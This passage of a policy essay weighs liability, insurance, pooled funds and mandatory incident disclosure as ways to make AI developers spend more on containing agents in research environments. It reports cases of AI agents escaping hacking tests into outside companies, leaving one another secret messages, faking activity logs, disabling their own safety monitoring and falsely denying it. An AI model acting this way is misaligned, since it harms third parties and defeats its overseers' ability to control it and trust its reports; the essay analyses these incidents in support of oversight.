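Developers may not pay damages until years after an escape, when the money is worth less and the executives responsible may have left. Weil replies that developers respond to what they expect to pay, so legislatures should set the rules before a disaster instead of waiting for courts to develop them. This would reduce uncertainty, but not the delay between an escape and the payment. Ramakrishnan points out that the delay can itself be dangerous. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take greater risks in the meantime, because only an enormous success could save it. In AI, that could mean racing to build a more powerful model.

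Another objection is that liability favours large companies. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who warned that differing state rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Damages themselves should not create this disadvantage, since a small company whose model has little hacking ability is unlikely to owe much. Legal fees are a greater problem, because a small company may pay nearly as much as a large one to defend a similar case. Legislatures could avoid most of this problem by applying strict liability only to models above a certain level of hacking ability.

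That limit would not help the small contractors that test the most capable models. If Porcaro's rule covered them, a victim could demand its full loss from a contractor, and a single escape could bankrupt the contractor. Some contractors might stop offering tests, leaving developers with fewer outside checks on their work. Ramakrishnan suggests that companies other than the developer be liable only for serious carelessness, and that nonprofit testers perhaps be exempt. The developer would then have more reason to check a contractor's work, because it would usually have to pay for the contractor's mistakes.

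## Whether insurance would raise spending

A small contractor cannot pay for the damage from a large escape, but it could buy insurance to cover it. The insurer would then have a reason to prevent escapes. Supporters of insurance hope that insurers would check a developer's containment before anything goes wrong, whereas courts can only judge it afterwards.

### How a premium can pay for a precaution

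Insurers have made people more careful in other fields. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged builders to use brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers profit from reducing risk, since they can win customers with cheaper policies and keep whatever they save on claims under policies already sold.

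An insurer can charge customers less if they have better controls, inspect those controls, refuse cover without them, and pool what it learns from many customers' losses. An example with invented numbers shows how a lower premium might change a decision. A contractor worth $20 million runs hacking tests, and an escape would do $200 million of harm. The chance of an escape is 2% a year, or 0.5% if the contractor spends $1 million on monitoring. Without insurance, the contractor can lose only its $20 million, so monitoring saves it an average of $300,000 a year, which is less than the monitoring costs.

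Now suppose the law requires the contractor to carry $200 million of insurance. An insurer whose premium equals its expected claims would charge $4 million a year without monitoring and $1 million with it. The $3 million discount makes the monitoring worth buying.

A large developer that could pay the $200 million itself would save the same $3 million in expected damages without any insurer. The discount therefore gives a company that is rich, well informed and patient no extra reason to spend on security. Insurance can still help if the company misjudges the danger, because a high quote or a refusal is a warning from an insurer with money at stake. It can also help if executives ignore lawsuits that may be years away, because a premium is due now.

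A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. In the earlier invented example, a developer could expect to pay for 5.6% of the harm its models did to outsiders. If the same were true of the contractor, the insurance discount for monitoring would shrink from $3 million to $168,000, and the contractor would not buy the monitoring. Insurance therefore cannot replace liability, and where liability is weak, an insurer has little reason to require precautions.

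### When the insurer cannot see the care

The discount also depends on the insurer knowing whether the customer has monitoring. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a customer that pays for monitoring gets no discount. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The table uses the same invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. Costs include the premium or expected damages, plus any spending on monitoring.

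| Company and cover | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, uninsured | 0.4 | 1.1 | No monitoring |
| Contractor, fully insured by an insurer that can see the monitoring | 4 | 2 | Monitoring |
| Large developer, uninsured | 4 | 2 | Monitoring |
| Large developer, fully insured by an insurer that cannot see the monitoring | 4 | 5 | No monitoring |

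Insurance makes the contractor in the second row more careful and the large developer in the last row less careful, so that the large developer's risk of an escape is four times what it would be without cover. The same policy can help or harm, depending on what the insurer can see and whether the customer could have paid for the damage without insurance.

Insurers often reduce moral hazard with a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. Monitoring cuts the chance of an escape by 1.5 percentage points, so it saves the large developer 1.5% of the deductible on average. The deductible would have to be about $67 million for that saving to cover the $1 million cost of monitoring. A contractor worth $20 million could not pay that much, so this remedy would not work for the company that most needs insurance.

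An insurer can also refuse to pay if the customer did not maintain the security controls it promised. But the victim of an escape would then go unpaid, unless the law made the insurer pay first and recover the money from its customer later.

Adverse selection is a separate problem. Suppose half of all developers monitor their tests whether or not they have insurance, and each expects to cause $1 million of losses a year, while each of the others expects to cause $4 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would have to charge the average, $2.5 million. The careful developers may then decide to go without insurance, leaving the insurer with the careless ones and a premium of $4 million.

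Car insurers learn which drivers are careful from large numbers of crashes. Serious escapes are too rare for insurers to judge AI developers this way. With the chances above, a careless developer would go ten years without an escape 82% of the time, and a careful one 95% of the time, so an insurer would learn little from even a clean decade. It would learn more by inspecting the developer's controls, and it could make the kind of access that METR had at OpenAI a condition of cover.

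The insurer would also need to understand the models. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted access to the most capable models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The Washington think tank CSIS quotes this in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) and regards insurers' inability to see what their customers do as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI.

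### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s, and in theory this cover could have made the internet less secure. *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) models a network in which each user's risk depends on both their own security and everyone else's. In the model, when insurers cannot see how careful users are, an insurance market usually does not survive. Where one does, policies cover only a small part of the loss, and security is worse than it would be without insurance.

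More surprisingly, security usually fell even when insurers could observe it perfectly and enforce their requirements. Users were better off because they no longer carried the risk, but an insurer competing for their business had no reason to demand precautions that mainly protected other people.

This second result applies only partly to containment. The model concerns insurance for a user's own losses, whereas liability insurance pays for harm to others. A liability insurer would therefore want a developer to protect other people wherever the law made the developer pay for harming them. It would not care about harm for which nobody can successfully sue, such as many purely financial losses.

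In practice, cyber insurers did fairly little to improve their customers' security. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore were sceptical in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), which examines how insurers assess customers, prescribe controls and help after an attack, and how market pressures limit these efforts. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff were harsher in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, enforced them unevenly, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

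Others think cyber insurance worked well. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits insurers' long questionnaires and lower premiums with improving security at many companies. Questionnaires may well have spread basic precautions, but they are a poor way to find a gap in a research environment. In June 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully described extensive monitoring, and an insurer would have learned of the gap only by asking specifically about hacking tests.

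Insurers also had trouble learning from attacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers commonly take charge of the investigation after a breach so that its findings stay confidential if someone sues. Lawyers often limit what investigators write down, and some tell them to leave out recommendations or not to produce a written report. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and its insurer may learn almost nothing.

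A developer's insurer could require a written report before paying a claim. But the insurer pays the damages if the victim wins, and a frank report would help the victim. The insurer therefore wants to know what went wrong but does not want a court to find out.

### When insurance reduces harm

Fire and car insurers seem to have done better, so these failures do not show that insurance never works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain the difference and applies the answer to frontier developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, though he says the company did not fund the research.

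Trout compares how careful companies are with and without insurance. Insurance creates moral hazard, which makes companies less careful, but insurers also work to reduce losses. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts more than offset the moral hazard.

Trout first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance. Some cannot pay for all the harm they might do, some expect a government rescue, and some are overconfident or racing their competitors. If none of these applies, an insurer has nothing to correct and can only make things worse. Trout finds most of these problems among frontier developers, especially for catastrophes. He expects less benefit from insuring small losses and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

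This reasoning applies well to a catastrophic escape from a research environment. But on Trout's account, insuring a large developer against an escape as small as the one into Hugging Face would do little good.

The second step is to ask whether insurers would actually make the effort. Trout considers four things, and frontier developers do badly on some of them:

| What matters | How it applies to containment |
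|---|---|
| The customer | There are very few frontier developers, and they know far more about their models than an insurer does |
| The risk | Serious escapes are rare, costly and new, and the danger changes with each model |
| The insurer | A general insurer has little reason to acquire expertise for a handful of customers |
| The market | Competing insurers may cut prices and ease their conditions to win business |

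Trout proposes that a single specialised insurer cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One insurer would see every developer's incidents, would have no competitors to undercut, and would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. He doubts that such an insurer would appear by itself, so he wants the law to require this cover. The requirement would not apply to routine losses, and developers could not meet it with a pure captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure only itself. A captive moves the risk around within the company and brings in no outsider to check the controls.

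Trout would ideally make the insurer a mutual, owned by its customers, who share its losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), written with Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that a mutual for frontier developers enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work at AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make developers share one another's liabilities. It points out that many of the largest American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, although they compete fiercely for clients.

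The invented figures used earlier show why members would watch one another. Suppose four large developers split all losses equally. If one spends $1 million on monitoring, it prevents $3 million of expected losses but receives only $750,000 of the benefit, so it would not spend the money on its own. The other three would receive the remaining $2.25 million, so they would want to make monitoring a condition of membership. If all four adopt it, each spends $1 million and saves an expected $3 million.

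This works only if members can inspect one another's research environments, which rivals may refuse to allow. The mutual could instead hire its own inspectors and keep their findings from the other members. A harder problem is that the members would write their own rules. They might agree to omit a rule that would slow all four of them down, particularly if it mainly protected people who could not sue.

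Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside strict liability or a rule that makes one company solely responsible. The insurer can then estimate its losses without guessing what a jury will consider careless. This adds to the legal scholars' arguments for strict liability.

### A design for insuring AI agents

In July 2026, a larger group set out a more detailed plan in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The group includes people from insurance companies, universities, RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI, although the named authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if the industry builds eight things together.

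| Part of the plan | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared database, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents |
| Research on linked losses | Scenarios in which one failure harms many customers at once |
| Standards | Detailed safety rules, and accreditation for auditors |
| Contracts | Policies that state clearly which AI losses they cover |
| Choosing customers | Questions about safeguards, and tests that simulate attacks |
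| Pricing | Premiums based partly on test results and safeguards |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and help with repairs while a policy runs |
| Claims | Written technical reports on major incidents, and lessons for future policies |

The proposal to price policies from tests is the most useful for containment. The length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a record of past losses goes out of date before it is long enough to use. An agent could be handling tasks eight times longer at the end of a one-year policy than at the start. Without waiting for a disaster, an insurer can simulate an attack on a developer's containment that takes account of the developer's latest model. Agents' failed attempts to get out of a sandbox would also be informative, and developers have recorded many of them.

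But Trout and colleagues mostly have in mind businesses that use agents, and part of their plan does not apply to the companies that make agents. For instance, they suggest that insurers work with the model's provider to monitor how a customer uses the model. When the customer is itself the provider, the insurer would be relying on the company it is supposed to monitor.

They recognise that ordinary insurance would not cover the worst cases, including loss of control over a model. For these they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government support, special liability rules and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, their money pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also compel developers to adopt tougher safety standards. In a hypothetical example,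 investors who thought poor containment raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% would want about $10 million more interest a year on a $1 billion bond. That would be a strong incentive to improve containment if investors could judge it, but outsiders have found this difficult.

### The market in 2026

Insurers, however, were moving away from covering AI losses. Most older business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that remove this cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that write computer code. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions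 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer who handles insurance disputes says these clauses set off an "AI exclusion boom".

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance companies have asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and that regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Some insurers only want the option. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, shortly before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the drafting office's parent company confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

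Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not much for companies of their size. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which is less than 0.04% of its $852 billion valuation. A policy that small probably doesn't change how careful OpenAI is. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both developers have reportedly considered setting up their own insurers, known as captives.

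In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The company added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one does not mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But it is consistent with what the insurance industry says. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide frontier models.

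A developer may not want more insurance anyway. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post about a possible new business, ruled out frontier developers as customers because they are large enough to bear most losses themselves and know much more about their models than an insurer would. Both points support Trout's view that a market for catastrophe insurance will not appear unless the law requires it.

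CSIS worries about the exclusions mainly because businesses may be slower to adopt AI if they cannot insure it. The effect on containment is less clear. A large developer without insurance has to pay any damages itself, which avoids the moral hazard that insurance can create. A contractor without insurance may be unable to pay. Victims would then go uncompensated, and no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect the contractor's tests.

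Victims' insurance may affect developers' spending more than developers' insurance does. An insurer that pays for the damage from an intrusion can usually sue whoever was responsible, on its customer's behalf. It has lawyers, and it may have fewer reasons than a small technology company to stay on good terms with OpenAI. More lawsuits would give developers more reason to spend on containment. But an insurer gains the right to sue only by paying, and some victims may not be covered. After the July intrusion, security chiefs were advised to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that covers only misuse by employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent.

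CSIS proposes that the federal government build a database of AI incidents, bring state and federal officials together to limit the broadest insurance exclusions, prepare support for catastrophic losses, and license independent organisations to verify AI systems. The last idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report. AI Frontiers objects that such organisations, unlike insurers, would have no money at stake if they approved an unsafe system.

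The database would help insurers set prices, but CSIS underestimates how hard it would be to include escapes. CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than ordinary security failures, because learning that a model invented a medical code does not help an attacker. A report on an escape, though, could describe an unpatched flaw, so it would need the same protection as other security reports.

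Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Several companies now sell AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Abraham and Sharkey may be right about ordinary business losses. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and, if its critics are right, never did much for security, so an AI insurance market that developed the same way would not solve the containment problem.

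### Nuclear power as a model

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a serious reactor accident at a price electricity companies could afford. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of government cover. As the industry grew, Congress replaced most of the government's share with a fund that all operators would pay into after an accident.

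| Layer | Who pays today | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through a policy that each plant must buy | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, after an accident that exceeds the first layer | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or some $15 billion in total |
| Above both | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

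The newsletter aashishreddy describes how these layers encouraged care. The insurers formed a syndicate that sent its own engineers to help prevent losses. Because every operator might have to pay for an accident at any plant, each had a reason to care about safety at the others, which is partly why the industry set up a body to police itself.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for advanced AI, with compulsory private insurance, a shared industry fund and federal support above both. CSIS reports that the July plan for insuring agents suggests about $500 million from private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS would delay the government layer until there is enough loss data to design it properly.

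Critics call the Act a subsidy because an operator owes nothing for harm above the limit. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got about a tenth of that. A limit can also leave victims or taxpayers with most of the cost. If an accident did $100 billion of harm, the first two layers would cover less than a sixth of it.

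However, a limit on liability does not always make a company less careful. The hypothetical developer described earlier, worth $2 billion, spent $9 million on containment instead of the ideal $49 million because it could lose only what it owned. If the law required it to buy $16 billion of cover, at a premium that reflected its containment, its combined spending on containment and insurance would be $89 million with the lower containment budget and $65 million with the higher one. It would therefore spend $49 million on containment, even though two thirds of the possible $50 billion of harm remained uncovered. Any amount of cover above $10 billion would have this effect, but a policy the size of OpenAI's would not change the developer's choice.

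That result depends on a premium that rises when the developer is careless. Operators in the nuclear fund all pay the same for each reactor, whichever plant had the accident, so a careless operator bears only a small part of the cost it imposes on the fund. An AI fund would have far fewer members. If four developers guaranteed $20 billion, each could owe $5 billion for another's mistake, which would give them a strong reason to watch one another but could ruin the smaller ones. One fault could also lead to several claims at once. Anthropic and Meta both had models escape through test environments from the same contractor.

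CSIS doubts that the nuclear model suits AI in general, because a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, whereas the United States has only about a hundred reactors, all in known locations. Research environments are much more like reactors in this respect, because a few companies run the most dangerous tests and legislators could name them in a law. But a serious reactor accident is hard to miss, while two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice the intrusion. An insurer can wait for claims from a reactor's neighbours, but it would have to search a developer's records to find out whether there was anything to pay for.

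Price-Anderson is also weak evidence of what insurance can do by itself. A federal agency licenses and inspects every American reactor and can order it shut down, so nobody can easily tell how much of the industry's attention to safety is due to its insurers.

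## Whether mandatory disclosure and outside audit would raise spending

Customers, insurers and courts can reward good containment only if they know about it, and so far they have mostly relied on what developers chose to tell them. A law could require developers to report escapes, or to publish in advance how they secure their research environments. Incident reports help victims repair the damage and warn other developers, while descriptions of security practices can expose gaps before anything goes wrong. For example, an honest list of the tests OpenAI monitored in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, would have shown that it was not monitoring ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the intrusion.

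Disclosure does not protect anyone by itself. Spending rises only if someone reacts to the information, or if the developer expects them to.

### Why careful developers do not simply prove it

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a disclosure law might be unnecessary. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* consider sellers who can prove their quality for free. The best seller does so because buyers would otherwise pay it only the average price. Buyers then know that every silent seller is worse than the best, so the next best proves its quality too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers therefore assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

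The argument holds only if proof is cheap and buyers care about the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers' containment scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay a developer $1 million more for each point they believe it has. If proving a score costs $10 million in staff time, outside assessors and exposed secrets, developers scoring below 20 are better off not proving theirs. Now suppose customers pay only $150,000 a point, because containment mainly protects other people. Even a developer with a perfect score would earn only $7.5 million more by proving it than by being assumed average. That is less than the cost of proof, so no developer would prove its score.

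Buyers must also know that the seller has something to reveal. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that otherwise a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. If proof were free but a random half of developers had never examined their own containment, any developer that knew its score was below about 41 would stay silent. Anthropic did not search its records for escapes until July 2026, so in June an outsider could not tell whether a silent developer was hiding an escape or had never looked for one.

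The case for a disclosure law is therefore stronger for containment than for most products. But a law that only requires developers to report what they know would not solve Dye's problem.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights, and handle the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework does not have to list which tests they monitor or how they isolate them.

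A developer must also follow its own framework, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The penalty makes published promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise few specifics, since precise commitments are easier to break than vague ones. New York's RAISE Act tries to limit this by requiring the description to be "in detail", according to the State Senate's text.

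Both laws also require a report on each new model, but only when the developer releases it. Giving a model to an outside tester does not count as release, so the unreleased model behind most of the July intrusion needed no report. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment appears to have nothing to send.

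The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice published in 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
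| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | A new state AI office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents" that lead to certain kinds of harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither requires the developer to tell the victim.

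### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

Booth wrote that the state laws apply only if an incident risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The laws are slightly broader, but the July intrusion still isn't clearly reportable under them.

| Reportable under both state laws | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
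| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk, defined using the thresholds Booth describes | The harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the exception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. They thought it hardest to show that the intrusion, which injured nobody and did limited financial damage, demonstrated a materially greater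 risk of catastrophe.

The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local reported in September, citing the outside investigation, that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A model able to break into a company through unknown flaws arguably also makes a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the state ruled out an incident report before it had much of the information one might have contained. Arnold and Llerena had warned that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it.

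New York's law would probably have led to the same result, but it was not yet in force. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition.

The EU's rules come closer to covering the intrusion. The AI Act's list of harms includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include data protection. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But according to KQED, it was unclear in July whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the other model in the intrusion was not. OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to report the intrusion, although the European Commission could not fine it until August.

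OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, which would have met every deadline. The laws' narrow definitions matter more for companies that stay silent. Google knew of three intrusions in July and disclosed them only when a newspaper asked. Google says its models stopped once they identified where they were. If so, neither state law would clearly have required a report.

### How New York's threshold rose

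Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. According to a post that Booth quotes, the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

The earlier text largely supports him. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that the text covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and any critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the July incident well, and neither requires deception or an injury. The incident would still have had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so OpenAI's lawyers would have had something to dispute, though less than under the final law. The earlier version was also due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it,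 so if she had signed it unchanged in December 2025, it would have been in force well before July.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) confirms that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with nearly the exact wording of California's law, and that legislators won back a few stronger provisions. California had similarly narrowed its approach when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and later signed SB 53. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

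### Proposals since July

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models in training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

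The Hugging Face intrusion and Claude's entry into a company's database would clearly qualify, but a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data might not. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support the proposal. It had already decided to monitor its own tests, so a legal duty would add little to its costs and could raise its competitors' costs. That doesn't make the duty a bad idea, and a rule that also binds competitors removes part of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

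Legislators want to go further. California lawmakers questioned AI executives in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

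None of this had changed the definitions by mid-November. New York opened its registration website on 10 November with the original thresholds still in place (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

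Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step. Regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed, so the law collects evidence from companies that can inform better rules later. This aim is reasonable, but the law does not require a report of the best-documented escape so far, so it will not produce much of that evidence.

### How a report could change spending

Disclosure could increase what a developer expects to pay for an escape. In the earlier invented example, the developer expected to pay only $16.8 million of the $300 million of harm to outsiders, partly because victims often did not notice the harm or could not trace it. If the developer had to tell every victim, those obstacles would disappear, the expected payment would rise to $48 million, and the developer would spend about $17.2 million on containment instead of $14.2 million.

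Disclosure also makes other remedies more effective. Making every lawsuit succeed raised the developer's spending by about $1.6 million when victims might not notice an escape. If the developer had to tell them about it, the same change would add about $4.1 million, bringing the total to $21.3 million, still well below the $34.7 million that would be best for everyone.

The state laws would have little of this effect, even with a lower threshold. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised totals once a year. A state attorney general might receive a report and act on it, but a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on an official to tell it.

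Developers lose less by reporting a problem if the report is confidential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public admission costs a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that a developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of being exposed. Silence then costs an average of $2 million, plus 20% of any fine. The fine would have to exceed $40 million before a public report cost less than silence, but the maximum is $1 million in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. If a confidential report cost only $1 million, the developer would do better to report even without a fine. Legislators therefore have to choose between public reports, which put pressure on developers, and confidential ones, which developers are more willing to file.

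A duty to tell victims privately would be a good compromise. Victims could repair their systems and decide whether to sue, and the details would be kept from attackers. Anthropic voluntarily told its three victims privately in July.

### What older disclosure rules achieved

California began requiring companies to notify people of data breaches in 2003. Other states adopted similar laws at different times, so researchers can compare identity theft before and after. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) did this with reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average.

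This is a modest gain, and better security may account for only some of it. People who learn of a breach can also watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, which reduces theft even if the company's security doesn't improve. But many of the laws give companies a specific reason to spend on encryption, because they don't require notification if the stolen data was encrypted.

These laws also concern companies that lose their own customers' data. After the July intrusion, a similar duty would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face.

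The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a stricter rule for listed companies in 2023. A company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. It must also describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks.

The early filings were not very informative. Many companies reported incidents but said they had found no material effect, apparently filing as a precaution. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the official then in charge of company filings, asked them to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors could pick out the serious ones. The filings showed that a deadline can produce prompt notices, but they are not evidence that companies spent more on security.

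The SEC's test would also work badly for escapes. Five million dollars of damage to a stranger is unlikely to matter to investors in a company worth $852 billion. The company might have to report an escape because of the scandal that followed, but the harm alone would rarely require a report.

### What developers disclose by choice

OpenAI has published a good deal since July without any clear legal duty to do so. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, so outsiders learned of them months later. California alleges more than 80 losses of control. The two counts may use different definitions, which is itself a problem when the company decides what to count.

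Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This case fits the state laws' deception category better than the Hugging Face intrusion does, though a lawyer could dispute whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

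The delay did most harm in Australia. An OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, so for about three months it could not check what the agent had seen or fix the weakness it had used. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI already knew about the breach, because deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers an incident.

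Companies that disclose voluntarily also face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Every state action against a developer over the escapes has concerned OpenAI. A law that applied to all developers would remove some of this disadvantage.

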